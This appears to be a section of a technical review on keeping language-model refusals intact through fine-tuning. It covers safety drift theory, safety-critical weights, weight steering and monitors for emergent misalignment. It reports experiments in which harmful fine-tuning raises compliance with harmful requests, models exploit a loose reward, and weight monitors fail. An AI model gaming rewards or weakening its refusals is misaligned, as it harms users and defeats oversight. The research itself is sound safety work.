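Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues write this quartic law with an extra factor λ, but their γ already includes the safety curvature.

The two-weight model shows the mechanism. Take the usual safety loss, ½(d₁ + d₂)², and the fine-tuning loss

T(d) = −d₁ + d₂ + ½d₁².

At the start, gradient descent raises w₁ and lowers w₂ at the same speed, so their sum stays constant and safety is unaffected. As w₁ rises, the term ½d₁² flattens the slope of the loss along w₁, so w₁ slows down while w₂ keeps falling, and the sum drops.

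| Time | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Change in the sum | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.100 | −0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | −0.200 | −0.019 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.330 | −0.400 | −0.070 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.551 | −0.800 | −0.249 | 0.031 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the loss by 13 to 15, close to the predicted 16. Checking the first gradient would show exactly zero overlap with the safety direction. The two changes also keep the same signs throughout, so the sign test would give the same result at the harmless start and the harmful end.

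The general proof has a gap because its bound on the safety loss contains an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the quartic law for early training, the stage the law is meant to describe. A more careful expansion might close the gap, and the example shows that the mechanism is real. The proof also assumes that the curvature coupling exists, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning must damage safety in general.

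### What the experiments measured

In their first experiment, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every layer, as the first part of the condition requires. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this drop is automatic. The researchers did not measure the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation for their models, or track the safety loss over time to test the quartic law.

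In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score,

δᵀFδ,

where δ is the compressed weight change. The table shows harm ratings from 1 to 5 for some of the datasets, after training all the weights.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 problems from GSM8K | 3.42 | 1.38 |
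| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score generally separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones, including the bad medical advice. It did not single out one set of ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers had selected because they tend to break safety. That set raised the Llama model's harm rating to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new leading directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture, or that the score would need to include curvature.

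Even where the score worked, it is limited evidence that an update's direction matters. The score grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that produces larger updates gets a higher score even if their direction is no worse. Comparing updates of equal length would show whether direction matters. An engineer can compute the score before testing the model's answers, but only after training, because it requires the finished weight change.

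### Which methods the criticism reaches

The drift argument applies more clearly to a single check before training than to a method that projects every update. If training removes the part of each step that lies along a fixed set of directions, the weights never move along those directions, whatever the curvature of the task loss. In the two-weight example, such a projection would keep the sum of the weights constant throughout training. The theorem covers training without a projection, so it doesn't prove that projections fail.

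A fixed projection can fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. Springer and colleagues show that this rotation does not necessarily cancel the drift, but they don't measure how fast it happens in a language model. They exempt projections that keep tracking the sensitive directions. AlignGuard-LoRA (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information to divide a LoRA update and penalises collisions between the parts. Springer and colleagues count it among the methods that constrain only first-order effects. A Fisher estimate from before training would not reflect later rotation, so such a method would need to update the estimate during training.

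SafeGrad recomputes the conflict at every step, and its KL loss is good at detecting drift. At the start, the model's predictions match the original model's, so the gradient of this loss is zero and no conflict is possible. After the weights have moved by d, the gradient is approximately Fd, which points along the safety-relevant part of that movement. In the two-weight example, the conflict appears as soon as the sum begins to fall. The method can still miss harm that doesn't show up on its 100 safety examples, and each correction is exact only for a very small step.

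SaLoRA and *LSSF* avoid part of Ponkshe and colleagues' criticism because they take their directions from activations on harmful prompts. These activations come from the behaviour that the engineer wants to protect, whereas the leading directions of a weight difference reflect everything that changed in training. SaLoRA also protects only 32 directions per layer, far fewer than the quarter or half that the projection experiments kept. However, activations from harmful prompts overlap with those from mathematics prompts, which suggests that the protected directions also serve other purposes. SaLoRA's difficulty in learning without special starting values is consistent with this, since protecting shared directions should make a new skill harder to learn.

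*LSSF* needs less separation than a filter does. A filter has to find directions that contain the harm in an update but not the skill. LSSF adds a change that already points towards refusal, so the directions can also matter for other abilities, as long as a modest movement along them restores refusals before it damages anything else. Its claim that safety is isolated from general ability conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, but it can score well even if that claim is false.

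All the negative results concern linear subspaces, as Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge. A network could instead separate the behaviours by input. The same weights might help with arithmetic on a word problem and support refusal on a harmful request, depending on which neurons the prompt activates. A projection applied to the weights is the same for every prompt, so it could not isolate such a mechanism. A training method that measures how its updates affect responses to both kinds of prompt might still preserve both behaviours.

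## Whether behaviours sit in separate weights

Sorting weight changes one by one works best if each weight serves mostly one behaviour. If mathematics depended on one set of weights and refusals on another, the engineer could undo every change to the refusal weights without losing mathematical ability, and would not need to compare signs. Comparing signs is supposed to help where the two sets overlap, but a change to a shared weight can affect both behaviours, so the decision to keep or undo it may not suit both.

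### Small sets of weights with large effects

Panigrahi and colleagues found early evidence for separation in their 2023 work on skill grafting. They copied the fine-tuned values of a tiny share of the weights into the original model, and this gave it most of the improvement that fine-tuning had produced on the task. A few weights can therefore be enough for a skill, and the masks of Wang and colleagues suggest the same for merged models. But those weights may also serve other skills, and a different set might have worked just as well.

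*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* ranks weights by how much safe behaviour depends on them. Its score, the Expected Safety Impact, is

ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|.

S is the average probability, as estimated by a separate judge model, that the model's answers to harmful prompts are safe. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so the researchers replace each chosen word with a weighted mixture of words before they differentiate. The factor σ(θᵢ) is a standard deviation that represents how far fine-tuning would typically move the weight. The researchers compute it from a single finished model, which has only one value for each weight, so it is presumably the standard deviation across a group of weights, such as a matrix. If so, all weights in a group share the same σ, and their ranking within the group depends only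 on the gradient.

The Expected Safety Impact doesn't use the weight change, and its absolute value discards the direction in which a weight affects safety. Unlike Fisher importance, it averages the gradients before removing their sign. If a weight has a gradient of +1 on one harmful prompt and −1 on another, its average gradient is 0 and its average squared gradient is 1, so the Expected Safety Impact would rank it as irrelevant and Fisher importance would rank it as important.

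To test the ranking, the researchers added random noise to the top-scoring weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that the models then fully complied with. SNIP is an older score that multiplies each weight by its gradient.

| Model | No noise | Random 1 percent of weights | Top 1 percent by SNIP | Top 1 percent by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
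| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

Refusals depend much more on some weights than on others. The noise probably didn't just break the models, because only answers that carried out the whole request counted. But the comparison doesn't include mathematics or any other skill, so the top 1 percent of weights could be just as important for those.

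Random noise lowered safety in every model, even though it raises and lowers weights equally often, so its first-order effect on safety should average zero. Changing these weights in either direction seems to weaken refusals, which supports ranking weights by importance but gives no reason to consider the sign of the change.

The researchers also trained only the top 1 percent of weights, for 100 steps on safe answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered compliance with HarmBench requests from 72.4 to 7.2 percent. Training all the weights lowered it to 6.0 percent, and training a random 1 percent lowered it only to 61.2 percent. In two other models, training the top 1 percent kept general abilities close to their original level, while training all the weights reduced them. This is good evidence that training a small set of weights can add refusals without much damage elsewhere.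 The engineer's problem is different because the harmful changes have already mixed with useful ones.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

In a related experiment closer to the engineer's case, the researchers fine-tuned chat models on GSM8K but trained only the 10 percent of weights with the lowest scores. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns again show rates of full compliance. The last column is for WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests.

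| Model | Weights trained | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 71.1 | 15.0 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | random 10 percent | 77.8 | 26.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | lowest-scoring 10 percent | 78.0 | 15.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | 74.5 | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | random 10 percent | 80.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
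| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | lowest-scoring 10 percent | 81.3 | 13.1 | 37.9 |

Training only the low-scoring weights taught the model mathematics as well as training random ones did, and damaged refusals far less. The abstract's figure for the loss of safety, within 1 percent, is slightly too favourable, because compliance on WildJailbreak rose by up to 2.0 points across the three tasks tested. This is still the strongest evidence that choosing which weights to train can separate mathematics from refusals. It would be stronger if the researchers had checked that both sets of weights changed by the same amount.

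The experiment doesn't show that safety sits in the top 1 percent of weights, because the method froze 90 percent of the model. Choosing the trainable weights at random also freezes about nine tenths of the top 1 percent, yet compliance with HarmBench requests still rose by about 11 points. Either training the remaining tenth of the top 1 percent was enough to weaken refusals, or changes to other weights weakened them. Freezing all of the top 1 percent and training a random tenth of the other weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

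Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that safety depends on sparse regions of a model, but that freezing those regions during fine-tuning did not preserve it. These results are compatible because damaging a few critical weights can break a behaviour, while fine-tuning can also override it through weights that were not critical before.

In the earlier two-weight model, for example, safety depends only on the sum of the weights. If the engineer freezes the first weight at 0.5, training can still lower the second to −0.1. The sum is then 0.4 and the safety loss is 0.18, as in the unaligned model.

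Choosing weights before training also differs from sorting a finished delta. When most weights are frozen, training has to fit the task by changing only the rest. In ordinary training, all the weights change together, so the changes to low-scoring weights may have little effect if the others are removed. The GSM8K result therefore supports restricting which weights are trained more strongly than it supports editing a finished delta.

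### Two behaviours in one weight

A network can store more features than it has numbers to store them in, which is called superposition. Each feature is then a pattern across several numbers, and these patterns overlap. The features therefore interfere with one another, but the network can still work well if they seldom occur together.

Take a layer that receives two numbers and has three kinds of input to represent:

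- a word problem, as (1, 1)
- a harmful request, as (−1, 1)
- a request for a poem, as (0, 1)

The layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (0.2, 0.8). Suppose later layers use y so that a larger value improves the calculation on a word problem and makes a refusal more likely on a harmful request. At the start, y is 1.0 for the word problem and 0.6 for the harmful request.

The two behaviours need opposite changes to w₁. Raising w₁ increases y on word problems and reduces y on harmful requests. Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics raises w₁ by 0.2 and leaves w₂ unchanged.

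| Change to (w₁, w₂) | Effect on y, word problem | Effect on y, harmful request | Effect on y, poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0), from fine-tuning | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 0), after deleting the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1), a better repair | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |

The delta has only one nonzero entry, which contains both the skill and the harm, so a rule that keeps or deletes whole entries cannot separate them. The better repair halves the change to w₁ and also raises w₂, which fine-tuning did not change. Sorting the delta's entries cannot produce this repair. Adding the whole safety vector would produce it if that vector were (−0.1, 0.1), and removing the delta's component along the refusal direction would also produce it.

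The repair slightly changes how the model responds to requests for poems, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. This is a side effect of superposition, and a repair to a real model could have many small ones like it. Projections also work better in this example than they seem to in real models, because mathematics and refusals have perpendicular directions here, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no such clean division.

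### Components that span many entries

The layer's weights make more sense as a sum of two patterns:

(0.2, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.3, 0.3).

The first pattern contributes 1.0 on word problems and nothing on harmful requests. The second contributes 0.6 on harmful requests and nothing on word problems. Fine-tuning strengthened the first by a fifth, which adds (0.1, 0.1), and weakened the second by a third, which adds (0.1, −0.1). The two changes add up to 0.2 in w₁ and cancel in w₂. One could separate the delta into a good part and a bad part by pattern, but this division isn't visible in its individual entries.

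Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for such patterns in trained networks. Two versions date from 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced an adversarial version. These methods write a network's weights as a sum of components and try to make as few of them as possible necessary on any one input. A component as large as the whole network would be expensive to store, so the stochastic and adversarial versions use smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix:

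W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over the components c.

Each component responds to inputs along v_c and produces output along u_c. The matrix entry in row i and column j is the sum of u_c,ᵢ · v_c,ⱼ over all components, so many components can contribute to a single weight. One component can also affect every weight in a matrix. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an attention matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, so a component described by 1,536 numbers can affect all 589,824 weights.

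Weakening one component by a tenth changes each entry by −0.1 · u_c,ᵢ · v_c,ⱼ, so the weight decreases where u_c,ᵢ and v_c,ⱼ have the same sign and increases where their signs differ. A single change to one mechanism therefore appears in the delta as a mixture of increases and decreases. Without knowing u and v, one cannot tell from the sign of any one entry whether the mechanism became stronger or weaker.

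To check that a component is unnecessary on an input, the methods remove it fully or partly, in varying combinations with other components, and compare the outputs with the original model's. The stochastic version picks combinations at random, while the adversarial version searches for the one that changes the outputs most. Combinations matter because effects can cancel, as they did in the harmless delta of the two-weight model. If removing two components together changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output, the method has to count both as necessary.

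In toy networks with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered those mechanisms even when they were in superposition or did not match individual neurons, attention heads or layers. Researchers have also used it to find induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task. Bushnaq and colleagues applied an adversarial version of the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position in a text.

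Many of these components have recognisable roles. One in the first matrix of a layer might respond to forms of "to be", another to punctuation. A pair of components, one for queries and one for keys, directs attention to the most recent words. Both have sizeable weights in several attention heads. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other query components did not. The researchers also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts expressions of emotion.

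A useful test suggests that the method finds components rather than inventing them. When the researchers gave it between half and four times the usual number of components, the number it used stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. With transcoders, a common alternative that imitates a layer with a large set of simple units, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

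The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text, compared with 2.94 when only the components the method identifies as necessary are used. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 percent of its training. Combinations of the supposedly unnecessary components that are chosen to be harmful do much more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search for such a combination, and 25.3 after 160 steps.

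Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some individual components took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. They added a penalty to discourage this. Removing such a component to restore refusals could also remove an unrelated skill.

The main limitation for safety repair is scale. The decomposed model has about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-2-7b-chat, and it was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The results support components as a better unit than entries, but they don't yet include refusal components that an engineer could compare with a mathematics delta.

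### Neurons with one main job

For years, the standard view was that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no less mixed. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. If neurons are this mixed, the weights leading into them are unlikely to serve one behaviour each.

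Several publications from 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that has one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

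More systematic work gives it some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to untangle mixed concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases.

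But even if a neuron detects only one kind of input, a single weight can affect its response to several kinds. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs from the earlier example, has incoming weights (−1, 1) and fires when its weighted sum exceeds 1. The sum is 0 for a word problem, 1 for a poem and 2 for a harmful request, so the neuron fires only on harmful requests. On a word problem, the first weight's contribution of −1 cancels the second's +1, and the neuron stays silent. If fine-tuning changes the first weight from −1 to 0.5, the neuron fires on word problems and no longer fires on harmful requests.

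In a real model, a neuron has thousands of incoming weights, each of which multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate can contain parts of many features, even if each neuron that takes it as input responds to only one feature, and the choice of axis is partly arbitrary. A neuron's incoming weights together determine what it detects. The new findings therefore strengthen the case for judging a neuron's weights as a group, but they give little support to tests on single weights.

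A neuron with one function can also serve several behaviours. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. Resetting this neuron to make the model forget hacking tools could damage its knowledge of the Bible. Conversely, one behaviour can depend on many neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

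The number of neurons involved seems to grow with the model. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations while raising the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. So even if a model uses only a small share of its neurons for each token, each behaviour could still rely on a great many of them.

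Neurons may still be a practical unit for inspecting fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons had acquired in pre-training, and that comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning helped uncover hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. An engineer could look for neurons whose role in refusals had changed and examine all their weight changes together.

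This would cover only the feed-forward blocks. The Expected Safety Impact study found that in dense models, which use all their weights on every token, many of the safety-critical weights were in the value matrices of the middle attention layers. Those matrices have no neurons of this kind. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the components of the attention matrices usually spanned several heads.

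## Adding and subtracting a whole behaviour direction

Because each behaviour involves many weights, an engineer may do better to use one complete vector for the behaviour than to sort the delta. RESTA and LSSF take this approach with the safety vector. It also works for other behaviours, and it has produced the best evidence that weight changes contain usable information about what a model does.

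### Subtracting a toxicity vector

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on online comments rated as highly toxic, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original model. They generated a thousand texts with each model, classified them with an automatic toxicity detector, and measured each model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia articles.

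| Model | Toxic texts (percent) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | over 10 billion |

Subtraction removed most of the toxic text, and a random vector removed none, so the direction of the edit mattered. A similar control on images gave a similar result. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while random vectors lowered it only to 60.9. Both edits reduced ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 72.9 percent.

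Perplexity rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9, but the random vector caused no rise, so the increase probably comes from something in the toxicity vector. A model that learns to write toxic comments also learns what online comments look like and how to write them fluently, and subtracting the whole vector removes some of that too.

### Removing the fault and keeping the fluency

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff: Model Deficiency Unlearning via Parameter-Efficient Module Operation*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Wu and colleagues. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B twice with LoRA, training an "expert" on ordinary instructions and answers and an "anti-expert" on untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote to the same instructions. Subtracting λ times the anti-expert's weight changes from the expert's made the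 resulting model's text repetitive once λ exceeded 0.6. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model with λ = 0.6 chose the tortoise and repeated itself at length.

Their alternative, extraction before subtraction, works row by row. Let p and q be matching rows of the expert's and anti-expert's deltas, and let p̂ and q̂ be the same rows scaled to length 1. The method treats p̂ + q̂ as the direction of general ability. It splits q into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it, then subtracts λ times the perpendicular part from p.

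The remainder equals ½‖q‖(q̂ − p̂), because the sum and the difference of two vectors of equal length are perpendicular. If p and q are equally long, the new row is therefore

p + (λ/2)(p − q).

The edit moves the expert further away from the anti-expert. Anything that both rows contain equally cancels in p − q, so it keeps its full strength in the result for any λ. Plain subtraction keeps only 1 − λ of it, which is 40 percent at λ = 0.6 and nothing at λ = 1. This loss probably explains why the text became incoherent.

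The table compares the two methods at their best settings, for experts trained on two instruction datasets. It reports truthful answers as a percentage on TruthfulQA and toxic answers as a count out of 200.

| Expert's training data | Measure | Expert | Plain subtraction | Extraction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Truthful answers | 31.3 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Toxic answers | 25 | 20 | 12 |
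| WizardLM | Truthful answers | 25.0 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| WizardLM | Toxic answers | 29 | 32 | 21 |

Truthfulness improved only slightly, and negligibly for WizardLM, while toxicity fell more clearly. At the same λ, plain subtraction reduced toxicity slightly more than extraction, as expected, since it removes twice as much of q. But λ could be raised much further with extraction before the text got worse, so extraction's best result was better.

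### Training a behaviour and its opposite

The extraction formula amounts to a contrast between a good and a bad fine-tune. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, make the contrast directly. They start from a model θ₀ and instruct it, through a system prompt, to show some trait while it answers simple questions. They collect a second set of answers with a prompt for the opposite trait. Then they remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of θ₀ on each set. With θ₊ and θ₋ as the two resulting models, the behaviour direction is

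w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The edited model can be θ₀ or a later fine-tune of it. Fierro and Roger call this method contrastive weight steering. They compare it with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights.

The first test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, on questions unlike the ones in training. Activation steering had a weak effect. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answers and not only their tone. A second test used a model fine-tuned on questions about greatest common divisors in which the user suggested an answer. The suggestion was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to copy the user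 would fail. Weight steering again reduced sycophancy better than activation steering did.

To test misalignment, they added a direction for "evil" and gave the model multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. Activation steering's effect carried over less well to direct answers. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

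The refusal experiment closely resembles the engineer's problem. Fierro and Roger fine-tuned a model on GSM8K without any refusals. Their only safety data was a narrow set of obviously harmful questions. They tested the model on harmful questions phrased like GSM8K problems, a case that weight disentanglement does not cover. Weight steering restored some of the lost refusals and preserved the gains in mathematics. Activation steering based on the same refusal data did not work.

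This is the best result so far for an engineer who has only a finished model and a few harmful questions. An engineer who can repeat the fine-tuning could instead mix the refusal examples into the GSM8K data, which is simpler and also generalised surprisingly well.

In these experiments, weight steering achieved more control before general abilities suffered. But Fierro and Roger measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could easily miss the repetitive writing that Hu, Li and colleagues saw after plain subtraction.

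### The same idea after reinforcement learning

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, contrast two models that differ only in how easily they could exploit their reward. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning. A loose reward checked each program only on small inputs, so a correct but very slow program could pass. A strict reward also used large inputs. Both runs started from the same model, and the edited weights are

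θ_α = θ_loose + α(θ_strict − θ_loose).

At α = 1 this is the strict model, and at α = 2 it is the same distance again beyond it. When the rows are equally long, extraction before subtraction with λ = 2 takes the same step, going from the anti-expert to the expert and then the same distance again beyond it.

Moving past the strict model reduced time-limit and memory failures below what either training run had reached. At α = 2, correct programs also ran faster, by an average factor of 1.14 (95 percent interval 1.04 to 1.27) on 141 problems that both this model and the strict one solved. The 32-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool solved a nearly constant share of hard problems for α between −0.5 and 1.5. It solved fewer at more extreme values because it often ran out of tokens before writing a valid program.

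The solve rate stayed constant, but the edited model wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones. The model could solve 47.2 percent of the hard problems at some values of α but not at others. Adding or subtracting a whole direction can therefore control a behaviour very well and still change which tasks the model can do.

### Why a contrast can work where an entry test fails

Suppose two fine-tunes teach opposite behaviours with the same questions and the same answer format. One can write their deltas as

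δ₊ = c + b + n₊ and δ₋ = c − b + n₋,

where c is what both runs learned, b is the behaviour, and n₊ and n₋ are incidental effects of each run. The contrast is then

w = δ₊ − δ₋ = 2b + n₊ − n₋.

The subtraction cancels the shared part c. Suppose a weight has c = 0.10, b = 0.01 and no incidental effects. Its two delta entries are then 0.11 and 0.09. They have the same sign and nearly the same size, so neither the sign test nor the magnitude test would reveal that the two runs train opposite behaviours. Their difference, 0.02, comes entirely from the behaviour. Real fine-tunes can look alike for this reason, as Gilestro found with models that had learned contradictory conventions from the same prompts.

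The incidental effects do not cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each run, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, much larger than the 0.02 from the behaviour. The sign of a single entry of w then matches the sign of the same entry of b only 61 percent of the time, so an engineer who used these signs to keep or delete entries would make the wrong decision for 39 percent of them.

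The random parts of w do much less harm when steering uses the whole of w. The effects of b add up over millions of entries, while the random parts mostly cancel out, as they did in the experiments with random edits. With these numbers, w has a cosine of 0.27 with b, only slightly below the level at which models often still worked after DARE. The engineer also sets the strength of the edit by running the model and measuring the behaviour, and so notices a useless direction early.

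This argument also points to a weakness in the safety vectors of Bhardwaj, Wu and their colleagues. Those vectors compare a harmfully fine-tuned model with the original θ₀, so they still contain c, including the format and topics of the harmful examples. That could be one reason why RESTA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's task accuracy so much. Comparing the harmful model with one fine-tuned on refusals of the same questions would cancel much of c, provided both runs used the same starting model and training settings.

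### Similarity to a direction as a monitor

A behaviour direction might also help to detect bad training. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Fierro and Roger computed the cosine between each fine-tune's weight change and an "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished fine-tunes on misalignment-inducing data from controls, and the method needed no examples of the fine-tuned model misbehaving.

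Fierro and Roger built the direction in two ways, once from the misalignment datasets and once from personality questions. The second version is more useful because an engineer could prepare it before knowing what harmful data to expect. They are cautious about practical use, since a single number that may be unreliable gives an engineer little to act on.

They used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than training all the weights, though the reason is unclear. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report a difference that might be relevant. They built a direction in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Then they measured how much of each weight update writes along that direction relative to a random one, so a value of 1 is chance.

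| Training method | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| All weights | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The LoRA update for insecure code stands out at 3.7 times chance, although that is only about 0.07 percent of the update's squared length. But the comparison doesn't establish that LoRA makes monitoring easier. Only 0.3 percent of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4 percent for LoRA, so its low value was correct. The difference also disappeared when Drake and Eberstadt used a direction built independently of their test questions, with values between 1.0 and 1.5 in every case. The overlap score from Springer and colleagues worked better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

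### What a monitor has to be compared with

Such a monitor needs harmless fine-tunes on similar data as its baseline, because chance is too low. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how far the first training step on different datasets points towards misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and only 0.000003 for a random direction, but it was 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat. The same insecure code framed as educational material, a much better control, gave a value only about 7 percent lower than the original.

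Paul (2026) reports better separation using several statistics together in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul trained some adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. A classifier that used the shape and direction of the weight changes told the two groups apart without error. In a pilot with six adapters, size alone did worse than chance. However, the final test set was tiny. All these adapters also used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and those within each group differed mainly in training length. The classifier may have recognised the two datasets more than the two objectives.

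Across 24 adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests. This is encouraging, but the score was unreliable for adapters made another way. When Paul wrote activation-steering vectors directly into LoRA matrices, the classifier rated every resulting adapter as healthier than every harmfully trained one, even though the steering adapters had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text.

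Cosines computed without a behaviour direction seem to be of little use. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) takes the cosine between a LoRA adapter's path just before and just after each step, while training switches from risky to safe data and back. This cosine spiked at step 200, but the misalignment scores showed no corresponding change.

Monitoring activations has produced better results. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven alignment-related directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the others. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also caused large movements, and only the pattern across all seven directions distinguished it from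 dangerous training. This suggests that a weight monitor might also improve with several behaviour directions instead of one.

### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If different kinds of harmful data changed a model in one common direction, a single vector could detect or remove emergent misalignment from all of them. Whether they do depends a lot on what one measures.

Nadaf compared three misaligned LoRA fine-tunes of the same model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After removing a component common to fine-tuning in general, Nadaf found that their activation shifts had a similarity of 0.90. Matched random adapters, a fairly demanding baseline, gave 0.11.

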